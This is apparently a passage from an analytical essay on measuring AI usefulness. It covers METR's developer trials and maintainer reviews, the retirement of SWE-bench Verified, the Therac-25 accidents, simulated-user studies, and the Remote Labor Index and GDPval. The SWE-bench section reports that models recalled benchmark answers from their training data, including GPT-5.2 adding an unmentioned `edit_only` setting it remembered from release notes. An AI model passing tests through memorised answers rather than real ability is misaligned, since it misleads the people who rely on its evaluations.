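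A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on 14 of them and 70% on the other six. The true saving is 24.5%, but if the developer keeps those six tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

Developers also found it harder to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran.

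Developers who refuse to work without AI show what they believe about it, but the first trial showed that such beliefs can be wrong. After that trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down on average. Some had found the work less tiring with it. Even so, METR is probably right that the second trial understates the benefit, because developers are much less likely to confuse two hours of work with twenty than to misjudge a saving of 20%.

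METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for things they would not otherwise do, such as building an interactive display of their data. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the sample may not be representative.

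The most recent result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't update the trials' estimates, because nobody worked without AI and everyone worked on the same script instead of their own project.

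### Whether maintainers would accept an agent's code

In both trials, a developer could supply knowledge the AI lacked. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent without that help, on 18 tasks from two of the first trial's projects. These tasks had taken developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests, which it had no access to, in 38% of attempts.

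METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to go into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke formatting rules. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a developer. These were rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects. They still help explain how AI could slow developers down even though METR's other tests suggested that the same model could complete about half of hour-long tasks.

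A larger study followed in March 2026, this time with real maintainers. METR (2026) recruited four from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or send back) by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs that CLARITI's developers also used, and 265 of the pull requests had passed its tests. METR also gave the maintainers 47 fixes by human developers, which the projects had merged years earlier, and did not tell them who had written each change.

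The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human fixes. To allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

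The adjustment relies on only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

Reviewers could reject code for poor quality, for breaking something else, or for failing to solve the problem. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted code hardly rose, but many fixes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

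Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it was smaller when METR counted only the models that led the field when they were released. It is therefore only weak evidence that models are learning to pass tests faster than they are learning to do the job.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human-written fixes had already been through review. METR says better instructions would probably remove many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

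### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

METR's studies show that tests can pass code that maintainers would reject. Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers pick out 500 sound tasks from a larger benchmark, and AI companies soon treated it as the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

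OpenAI had engineers check 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention. One task was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed.

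The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The tasks come from public projects, which AI companies use as training data. OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall specific tasks, and each could reproduce parts of the original fix or the task description word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, although the description did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have been added "around 4.1 or 4.2" and included it.

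The faulty tests also matter for METR's comparison, which assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failed fixes and found that the tests had rejected good work on only one of 27 tasks. Both findings may be correct, because OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that a model kept failing. But if good code fails more often than METR's small check suggests, the gap between test scores and acceptance is smaller than 24 points.

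OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. SWE-INTERACT took a third of its tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so broken tasks may have caused some of the failures that occurred there even with complete instructions.

### Whether unwritten knowledge is a lasting barrier

The second trial is evidence against a sceptical argument drawn from the first, that AI will always struggle in a mature project because the knowledge that matters most is in the maintainers' heads. The estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time to 18% less, even though the returning developers presumably knew at least as much about their projects as before and are unlikely to have written most of that knowledge down in the meantime.

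The ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell by about 31% (roughly 5% to 50%), if we treat the two estimates as independent 95% intervals. The comparison is rough, because six of the original developers did not return and those who did may have chosen different tasks. It still suggests that much of the original slowdown came from weak models and tools, which improved within months.

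The estimates show AI helping less in the new developers' younger and smaller projects, where less unwritten knowledge has built up. This also suggests that unwritten knowledge is not the main obstacle, because if it were, AI should have helped more in those projects, although the estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter.

Some apparently tacit knowledge is also written down in the project files. METR's staff read all 18 tasks in their 2025 study and concluded that none required private information, because the two projects hold their discussions in public and document their work well. Still, none of the submissions they reviewed was good enough. The jsdom agent likewise had plenty of examples of a proper test. Both agents had the information but did not use it, a weakness that training and better tools can plausibly fix.

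Models can search a whole project in minutes, which gives them an advantage because no maintainer remembers a million lines. One developer in the first trial asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of warning, and it found a function for this that he hadn't known existed.

Some evidence suggests that a project's records can supply what an instruction leaves out. GPT-5.2 filled such a gap when it recalled the `edit_only` setting, but it drew on release notes describing the finished fix, which no developer could have read before writing it. The TiGanEval results suggest that a project often contains the requirements an instruction omits, but agents often overlook them. Neither TiGanEval nor *SpecBench* compared the same agent with and without a project's history, so they can't show how much the history contributed.

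Some knowledge will not be in any record. The team may never have written down which customers depend on an old bug, what the real data looks like, or why it rejected an obvious design. Open-source projects are probably a favourable case for agents, because contributors who live far apart and don't know each other have to discuss their decisions in writing. A company whose engineers settle things in meetings will have fewer written records.

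An agent can often get this knowledge by asking, and the maintainer can save the answer for later sessions. The effort wasn't worthwhile for the jsdom maintainer's nine tasks, but it would be for a team that uses agents every day. The HiL-Bench results suggest that agents currently do their part less well than maintainers do, because models often carry on when they should stop and ask.

Some of a project's standards may also be impossible to write down. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted, so their standards depend partly on who is reviewing and when. A human newcomer overcomes the same difficulty by submitting changes and having experienced colleagues correct them. Agents had no such chance in METR's merge studies, so the studies can't show how quickly an agent would learn a project's standards from repeated corrections, or whether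 it could eventually maintain the project without the people who corrected it.

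## Therac-25 and simulated users: knowing how people will use software

Maintainers know their code, but designers also have to know how people will use it. The best-known example of getting this wrong is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files. The accidents it explains best happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the machine failed only when an operator corrected a typing mistake within a few seconds.

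### The accidents in Tyler

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper ones it turned the beam into X-rays, which took roughly 100 times as much current because a cone-shaped filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine produced the X-ray current without the filter in place, the patient would receive far too much radiation. AECL's previous model had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

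On 21 March 1986, a man came to the Tyler centre for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most patients were treated with X-rays. She moved the cursor back up, changed the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned on the beam.

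AECL's account of the software, which Leveson and Turner simplified, explains what went wrong:

1. After the operator entered the type of treatment, the software looked up the beam settings for it and began to set the machine's bending magnets. This took about eight seconds.
2. The software was supposed to check for corrections throughout this time. It paused several times while setting the magnets, but a programming mistake switched off the check after the first pause.
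3. The operator corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. A separate part of the program read the new entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
4. The part that controlled the beam missed the correction and kept the settings for X-rays. Nothing in the software compared the two.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Its dose monitor showed 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested, because the large dose had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine also displayed "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months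 later. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, about 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on 1 May.

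This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only if the correction was fast enough, and Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he couldn't reproduce the problem. After Hager told him how quickly to type, AECL produced a similar malfunction on its own machine.

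### What AECL did not know about operators

After early users complained that entering a treatment took too long, AECL let operators copy existing values by pressing the return key. But its engineers apparently didn't consider what the software would do when a practised operator used this shortcut at full speed. The company's quality assurance manager said the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Edward Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment.

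AECL also misjudged how operators would react to warnings. The machine stopped so often that a therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to them and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible, so pressing "P" was a sensible habit.

In Jackson's terms, the design relied on two false assumptions in K: that operators would take more than eight seconds to correct an entry, and that they would treat a malfunction message as a warning. AECL may never have written either one down. Like the assumption about landing gear on Flight 2904, both would have been easy to check if someone had thought of them.

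Beginners could trigger the fault too. The older Therac-20 had the same fault, and the University of Chicago used one for teaching. Frank Borger, a physicist there, noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class arrived. The students made many kinds of errors and corrected them in what he called "creative" ways, some of which triggered the fault. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 still had its protective circuits.

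Knowing how operators worked was essential for finding the fault after the accidents, but AECL could have prevented the deaths without that knowledge. Someone tracing the program carefully could have found the broken check without meeting an operator, and a hardware lock would have made the mistake harmless. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors but still put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without giving a reason. Leveson and Turner blame poor software engineering and overconfidence, and consider the particular bug less important than a design that relied on software alone for safety.

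### How simulated-user testing works

Designers usually learn how people will use a program by watching them try it. In a usability test, a researcher gives participants a task, such as buying a jacket, and records where they hesitate or go wrong. Recruiting participants is expensive, so several groups have tried simulating them with language models. These simulated users test the software itself, whereas those in SWE-INTERACT tested coding agents.

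*UXAgent* (2025) describes one such system, which works as follows:

1. The researcher describes one example user and the mix of people wanted, such as 10% on low incomes. A language model then writes as many personas as needed. Each new one starts from a randomly chosen earlier persona, which keeps them from all resembling the first.
2. Each persona goes to an agent that controls a real web browser. The agent receives a simplified version of the page's underlying text and can click, type, clear a field, go back or leave.
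3. A fast process reads the page, plans and acts. A slower one runs alongside it, reflecting on what has happened and producing the stray thoughts that people have while shopping.
4. The system records every action and thought. The researcher can replay a session or interview the agent about it.

The two processes share a memory. To decide which memories to retrieve, the system gives each one a score:

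score = w_type × (w₁ × importance + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × recency)

Importance measures how closely a memory relates to the agent's goal, so an advert should score low. Relevance measures how similar it is to what the agent is considering now. Recency starts at 1 and falls exponentially as the memory ages. The weights (the w terms) favour recent memories in the fast process and relevant ones in the slow process.

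In a trial, 60 agents visited a test shop to buy a jacket. Forty-five bought one, spending $57.50 on average, and sessions averaged about nine steps. Five usability researchers then examined the records as if they were planning a study. They rated the agents' behaviour 3 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness, apparently out of 5, and gave the interviews 4.8.

One of the researchers noticed that the non-binary personas bought less often and suspected that the shop had few unisex products. The records showed one of these agents searching for a unisex jacket, opening the page for a women's jacket, and buying nothing. The shop may really have lacked unisex products, but another researcher worried that the model was acting out stereotypes, and the records were not enough to tell which explanation was right. The trial did not compare the agents with real shoppers, and the system's designers present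 it as a way to rehearse a study before recruiting people.

UXAgent could not have found the Therac-25 fault because it took about eight seconds to produce each step, and the Tyler operator made several keystrokes in that time. An ordinary script can type at any speed, but somebody has to think of testing fast typing. UXAgent also ignored images and page layout, so it couldn't detect that a button was hard to see.

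### Simulated users compared with real ones

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated and real users on the same screens. The real users' clicks came from 12 first-click tests that organisations had run for their own purposes, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. A first-click test shows people a picture of a screen and asks where they would click to do something, such as activate a membership. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the same picture and instructions, a description of the participants, and a list of the places it could click, because it couldn't locate them accurately by itself. It then predicted what share of the group would click each place.

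| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks where the two sets of clicks differed significantly | 53% |
| Tasks where GPT's most popular click was also people's | 71% |
| Average share of options with the same rank in both sets | 16% |
| Average distance between the two distributions (0 = identical, 1 = no overlap) | 0.48 |
| Average number of different places clicked | GPT 5.4, people 9.0 |
| Average spread of clicks (0 = all on one place, 1 = evenly spread) | GPT 0.43, people 0.61 |

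The last row is a normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of clicks on place i, and n is the number of places. With only two places, 0.61 would mean that clicks split about 85 to 15, and 0.43 that they split about 91 to 9. The difference matters because designers run these tests largely to learn about the minority who click in the wrong place.

In most tasks, GPT predicted that nearly all the clicks would go to one place, whether or not it was the right one. People mistook one label for another with a similar name, tried to click on banners, and looked for a contact page when they were stuck. GPT seldom predicted any of this. It wasn't simply acting as a more competent user, because it predicted other mistakes, such as clicks on a search box that people had mostly ignored. A designer who relied on those predictions would have fixed the wrong things.

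The model's answers to questions about the screens were also too uniform. Its ratings clustered on the highest or second-highest score for every question, while people's ratings ranged from near-unanimous agreement to an even split. People explained their clicks by referring to their own lives or to something they had noticed in an earlier task, while GPT mostly quoted the labels on the screen. In one test, GPT's answers criticized a newly fashionable term and favored the older one. People also noticed that the term was new but had little trouble understanding it.

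Kuric and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 with and without step-by-step reasoning, with different kinds of persona, and with settings that made the output more or less random. None of these made the simulated users much more realistic. They conclude that language models can't reliably predict more complicated behaviour either. That is plausible, but they tested only two models, both from OpenAI and older than GPT-6 Astra. At least two of the three researchers also work for UXtweak, a company that runs a platform for this kind of user research and has an interest in the answer. The study compared GPT only with real users, so we can't tell whether an experienced designer would have predicted the clicks any better.

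Another comparison, *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), used mobile apps. In a cognitive walkthrough, an evaluator works through a task as a new user would, looking for steps that are hard to learn. The model navigated the apps very well but explored less than people did. This is a problem because designers need simulated users to get lost where people would. One prompt that improved the model's navigation may have reduced its exploration further by encouraging it always to choose the most promising next step.

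Simulated users are also too patient in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, all with the same AI agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and many of them rated the agent more favourably than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Neither study tested screens or buttons, but too much patience would be a problem there too. A simulated Therac-25 operator might read the Malfunction 54 message carefully every time, even after forty harmless warnings that day.

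Models do better when they inspect an interface as experts instead of imitating its users. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model checked two apps for usability problems and found 73% of them in one and 77% in the other. Five human experts found 57% and 63%, even with their findings combined. But heuristic evaluation compares a design with general rules, such as keeping labels consistent, and a problem found this way may never trouble a real user. A model can know these rules and still be unable to predict how many people will misread a particular label.

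Training on records of real behaviour may improve the predictions. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting alone failed to reproduce customers' behaviour over several steps of online shopping. It trains models partly on records of 52 Amazon shoppers who explained their choices as they made them, and describes other projects that reward a model for taking the same steps as a real shopper. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) trains computer-use agents to judge an interface's usability more as people do. This approach resembles the training that improved CLARITI's questions, but it needs data from real users first.

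### Models that look for hazards

A designer can also anticipate trouble without predicting what most users will do. Hazard analysis lists the ways in which a system and the people around it could cause harm, including unlikely ones. Leveson later developed a widely used method for this, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, such as a patient's injury, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action in the diagram, the analyst asks whether harm could follow in any of these cases:

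- Nobody takes the action when the system needs it.
- Somebody takes it when it is unsafe.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Each dangerous case then becomes a constraint on the design.

Correcting a treatment is a control action, so in an analysis of the Therac-25 the third case would lead the analyst to ask what happens if the correction arrives while the magnets are moving. The analyst wouldn't need to know how fast the Tyler operator typed. A reasonable constraint would be that the beam stays off unless the turntable and the beam settings agree. But the analyst would have to include the software in the diagram, and AECL's own safety analysis ignored software errors.

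This work is laborious and follows fixed questions, so it should suit language models. A system with 50 control actions produces 200 questions, before the analyst considers the different states each action might occur in. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts on an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system for managing electricity demand. It found that ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without human intervention, but could outperform the experts in a carefully designed collaboration with humans. Prompts written for STPA made ChatGPT's answers more relevant. Its analyses still tended to be more cautious and less comprehensive than the experts', which is a serious weakness when the aim is to miss nothing.

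That comparison is more than three years old and is weak evidence about current models. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues had models complete parts of analyses that engineers and researchers had made for real systems, and reported high accuracy. But checking a model against an existing analysis is a limited test, because the model gets no credit for finding a hazard that the engineers missed.

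A hazard analysis can also go wrong because of the tool that produces it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and finds, for example, that the tool could email a report while errors remain unresolved, or that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the results. Its remedy is 29 principles for the tool, each tied to a specific check in the code. These principles make the process easier to trust, but they don't show that the tool identifies as many hazards as an expert would.

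### Physical experience and access to users

Kuric and colleagues attribute the errors of simulated users partly to training on language. On this view, a model learns which words go together but lacks the perceptions, feelings and memories that lead a person to click. The same argument applies to workplaces, since nobody would have learned from a Therac-25 manual that operators pressed "P" without thinking or that the video display in Tyler was unplugged.

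But much of this knowledge does get written down eventually. Leveson and Turner, for example, documented that practised operators may outpace a machine and that people learn to ignore real alarms after frequent false ones. A current model was very probably trained on accounts of the Therac-25, so the case can't show whether the model could have foreseen the accidents. A fair test would need a recent failure absent from its training data.

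Records of use can supply some of the rest. A log with the time of every keystroke would have shown operators correcting entries within eight seconds and pressing "P" dozens of times a day. The machine kept no such log, and when users asked for a printed record, AECL told them there was not enough memory for one. Modern websites normally keep such logs, and a model can read far more of them than a person could. But a log wouldn't have shown why operators trusted the machine, or that nobody could see the patient. There is also no log until people start using the product, and how they used an old version may not predict what they will do with a new one.

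AECL's engineers could physically sit at the keyboard and type themselves, yet they failed to reproduce the fault until Hager told them one fact over the telephone, which he had learned by working with the operator and repeating what she did. Borger connected the blown fuses with the arrival of new students and then experimented. Hager and Borger were both experts on the machine, but they still needed to observe and test. Usability researchers are also cautious about relying on their own imagination. *UXAgent* notes that they may misrepresent users and introduce bias when they try to put themselves in the users' place.

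Expert-level work should therefore be judged by comparing a model with a professional when both can test a design with real people. None of these studies makes that comparison. They test whether models can replace users, which human experts can't do reliably either. A model could plausibly run a remote test by writing the tasks, reviewing the recordings and asking participants what confused them. GPT-4o's interviews with people playing salon owners suggest that it could do some of the questioning, which doesn't require predicting clicks.

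This weakens the sceptics' claim that models can't do this even in principle, because the missing facts about the Therac-25 were easy to put into words once someone had observed them. Whether models can do it within ten years depends partly on whether companies let agents contact users and run trials. Websites are the easiest case, since recordings and remote tests give a model much of what a human researcher would see. For equipment in hospitals or factories, a model would still need cameras or a person willing to visit the room and describe it, and someone would have to think to ask whether the operator can see the patient.

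## The Remote Labor Index and GDPval: whole projects and professional tasks

Writing software for hospitals, accountants, lawyers or jewellers requires knowledge of their work. Two tests from autumn 2025, GDPval and the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), measure how well language models do professional work in many fields, most of them outside computing, and their results seem to conflict. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 71% of GDPval tasks. On Scale AI's RLI leaderboard, the same model completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, though at a lower reasoning setting. Much of the gap probably arises because GDPval tasks typically require a document or spreadsheet, while RLI projects often require a video or 3D model. Neither test shows whether a model can learn a particular client's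 rules and exceptions, because both supply everything it needs to know about the client.

### Real freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, bought finished work from freelancers and gave the same jobs to AI agents. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and paid them about $41 for each old project. They collected 550 projects this way and a few dozen from elsewhere, and kept 240 in total.

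Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the product the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because of a few very large projects.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out much of what software engineers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and anything an evaluator couldn't view in a web browser. These criteria ruled out desktop and mobile apps, testing other people's software, and back-end development (the parts of a system that run on a server, out of the user's sight). The remaining projects include video, 3D design, graphics, audio and architecture, along with some websites, games and data analysis.

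The Remote Labor Index also dropped several kinds of writing because models could already do many of those jobs. Its score would be higher if it had kept them, so the score doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

An agent receives the brief and the files and is told not to ask questions. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each judges whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project passes or fails by majority vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

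Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about as often (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%). The follow-up checks are more reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every piece of AI work that had passed, and in a check of 50 projects they found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent at launch was Manus, a commercial product, with an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2% of the total, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. By July 2026 Scale AI's leaderboard included these results:

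| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The leaderboard gives no margins of error. If we treat the projects as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 5% to 13% for Opus 4.8.

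Better models account for only part of the rise. At launch, Scale AI's computer-use setup gave agents an hour by default, and no agent could spend more than $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the three newest entries had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed their work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

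Brand and Burnham note that Opus 4.5 already had longer time limits and more software, yet scored only about 4%. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, whose setups were nearly the same apart from the budget. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects.

None of these sources gives a separate rate for software. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues found that agents did well at writing code for interactive charts. But the agents struggled to check and correct their own work in web development and games, which requires clicking through the product and watching what happens. Some built web games that ran properly but looked amateurish. The Center for AI Safety says current models finish coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still lists playtesting a real-time game among the things they can't do.

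Most of the faults recorded at launch were production failures. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, damaged or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Avoiding these mistakes takes no special knowledge of film or architecture, so the low scores are poor evidence that models lack knowledge of these fields.

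### A dashboard and a puzzle game

One of the projects that an agent completed was an interactive web page about the World Happiness Report, which scores countries on how happy their people are. The brief supplied the data and called for a page where visitors could explore why some countries score higher than others. It required a world map shaded by score, with each country's name and exact score appearing when a visitor hovered over or clicked on it. A second chart had to show the components of each score and be linked to the map, so that selecting a country in one highlighted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built a page that the evaluators accepted.

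In Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) is that visitors can explore the reasons for the scores. The brief already contains much of the specification (S), because somebody had decided that a map and a linked chart would meet the need. An experienced analyst might have asked whether the chart would mislead visitors, since a component that is high in happy countries may not be what makes them happy. But the evaluators compared the page with the brief and the freelancer's version, so an agent had little to gain by raising the question.

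Another project, a web game called Mega Merge, was harder to complete by following instructions alone. Players drop objects into a box, where identical ones combine into something bigger. Some requirements are easy to check, such as a total file size under 5 megabytes and controls that work by both touch and mouse. But the brief also asked for relaxing background music and a "satisfying" sound whenever an object landed. To judge whether the game is satisfying, the agent has to play it and listen, and even then it has to guess what people will enjoy.

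### Experts' preferences in GDPval

*GDPval* starts from occupations instead of past jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI selected 44 occupations, including software development, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work. The benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, and 220 of them are public. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and Brand and Burnham describe most of them as research and writing.

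Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, then say which they prefer or call it a tie. At launch in autumn 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching the professionals' quality and had been improving at a roughly steady rate. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons, preferred the professional's in 26%, and called 14% a tie.

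Brand and Burnham summarise one of the public tasks, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a potential customer. The model receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It must also find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and make sure the quote complies with them. The result is another spreadsheet, which an expert compares with the one a professional made.

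This task does test knowledge of the field, because the model has to recognise which standards apply and what they mean for the equipment on offer. But the price list and the request contain all the information about this company and this customer that the task requires. A real account manager might also know that the hospital needs delivery before its new wing opens, or that the company never discounts a certain device. If the files don't mention these facts, the model can't lose points for overlooking them.

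Preferences also don't measure how bad the losing work was. Suppose a model's quotes are clearer than the professional's nine times out of ten, but the tenth contains a price that would lose the company money. The model would score 90%, but the company might be unwilling to use it without checking every quote.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is old by the field's standards. The *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranking, from the company Artificial Analysis, covers newer models and puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a nine-point lead means the first model would win about 51% of comparisons with the second. In the version that Brand and Burnham examined, another language model compared the models' work in pairs, and no human work was included, so the ranking can't show how far any model has passed the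 professionals.

### Why the scores are so far apart

A Remote Labor Index project takes four times as long as a GDPval task, but length may not explain the difference in results. Brand and Burnham describe a third test, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, that doesn't fit that explanation. Its tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The figures below are from Brand and Burnham's February 2026 comparison.

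| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | A written answer | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, images, 3D models, audio, web pages |
| Information supplied | Far more than necessary | Only what is necessary | Only what is necessary |
| Who judges | A model with a checklist | Experts, against a professional's work | Evaluators, against a professional's work |
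| Best score | 30% | 74% | 4% |

Models get only the middle score on the shortest tasks. Mercor deliberately made its tasks difficult for models, which probably explains some of this. But the Center for AI Safety found that within the Remote Labor Index, too, the three newest models succeeded on long projects at least as often as on short ones. A task that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing a piece of music, may still be too hard for a model.

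The type of product is a better explanation. Models are much weaker with images, sound and 3D shapes than with text, and the early agents also had poor tools for making them. Photoshop and other common design programs don't run on the Linux computers the agents used. Some agents had to make their videos with a separate video generator, which tended to garble on-screen text.

The two tests' standards for success are more alike than their descriptions suggest. In both, work that equals the professional's counts as a success, if we include GDPval's ties. The Remote Labor Index probably sets a somewhat higher bar, because clients had paid for most of its professionals' work, whereas GDPval's professionals did theirs for the test. That difference can hardly account for a gap of 70 percentage points.

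APEX-Agents is the only one of the three that mixes the files the model needs with many irrelevant ones, including duplicates, half-finished work and the files of unrelated clients. In one task, the model must decide whether a leak exposed personal data as European law defines it, while its folders also hold privacy laws from outside Europe and another client's papers. The model can look up the public legal definition, but working out which papers matter to this client is harder. This may be one reason why models can do worse on a two-hour task than on a seven-hour one.

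### What a client's acceptance measures

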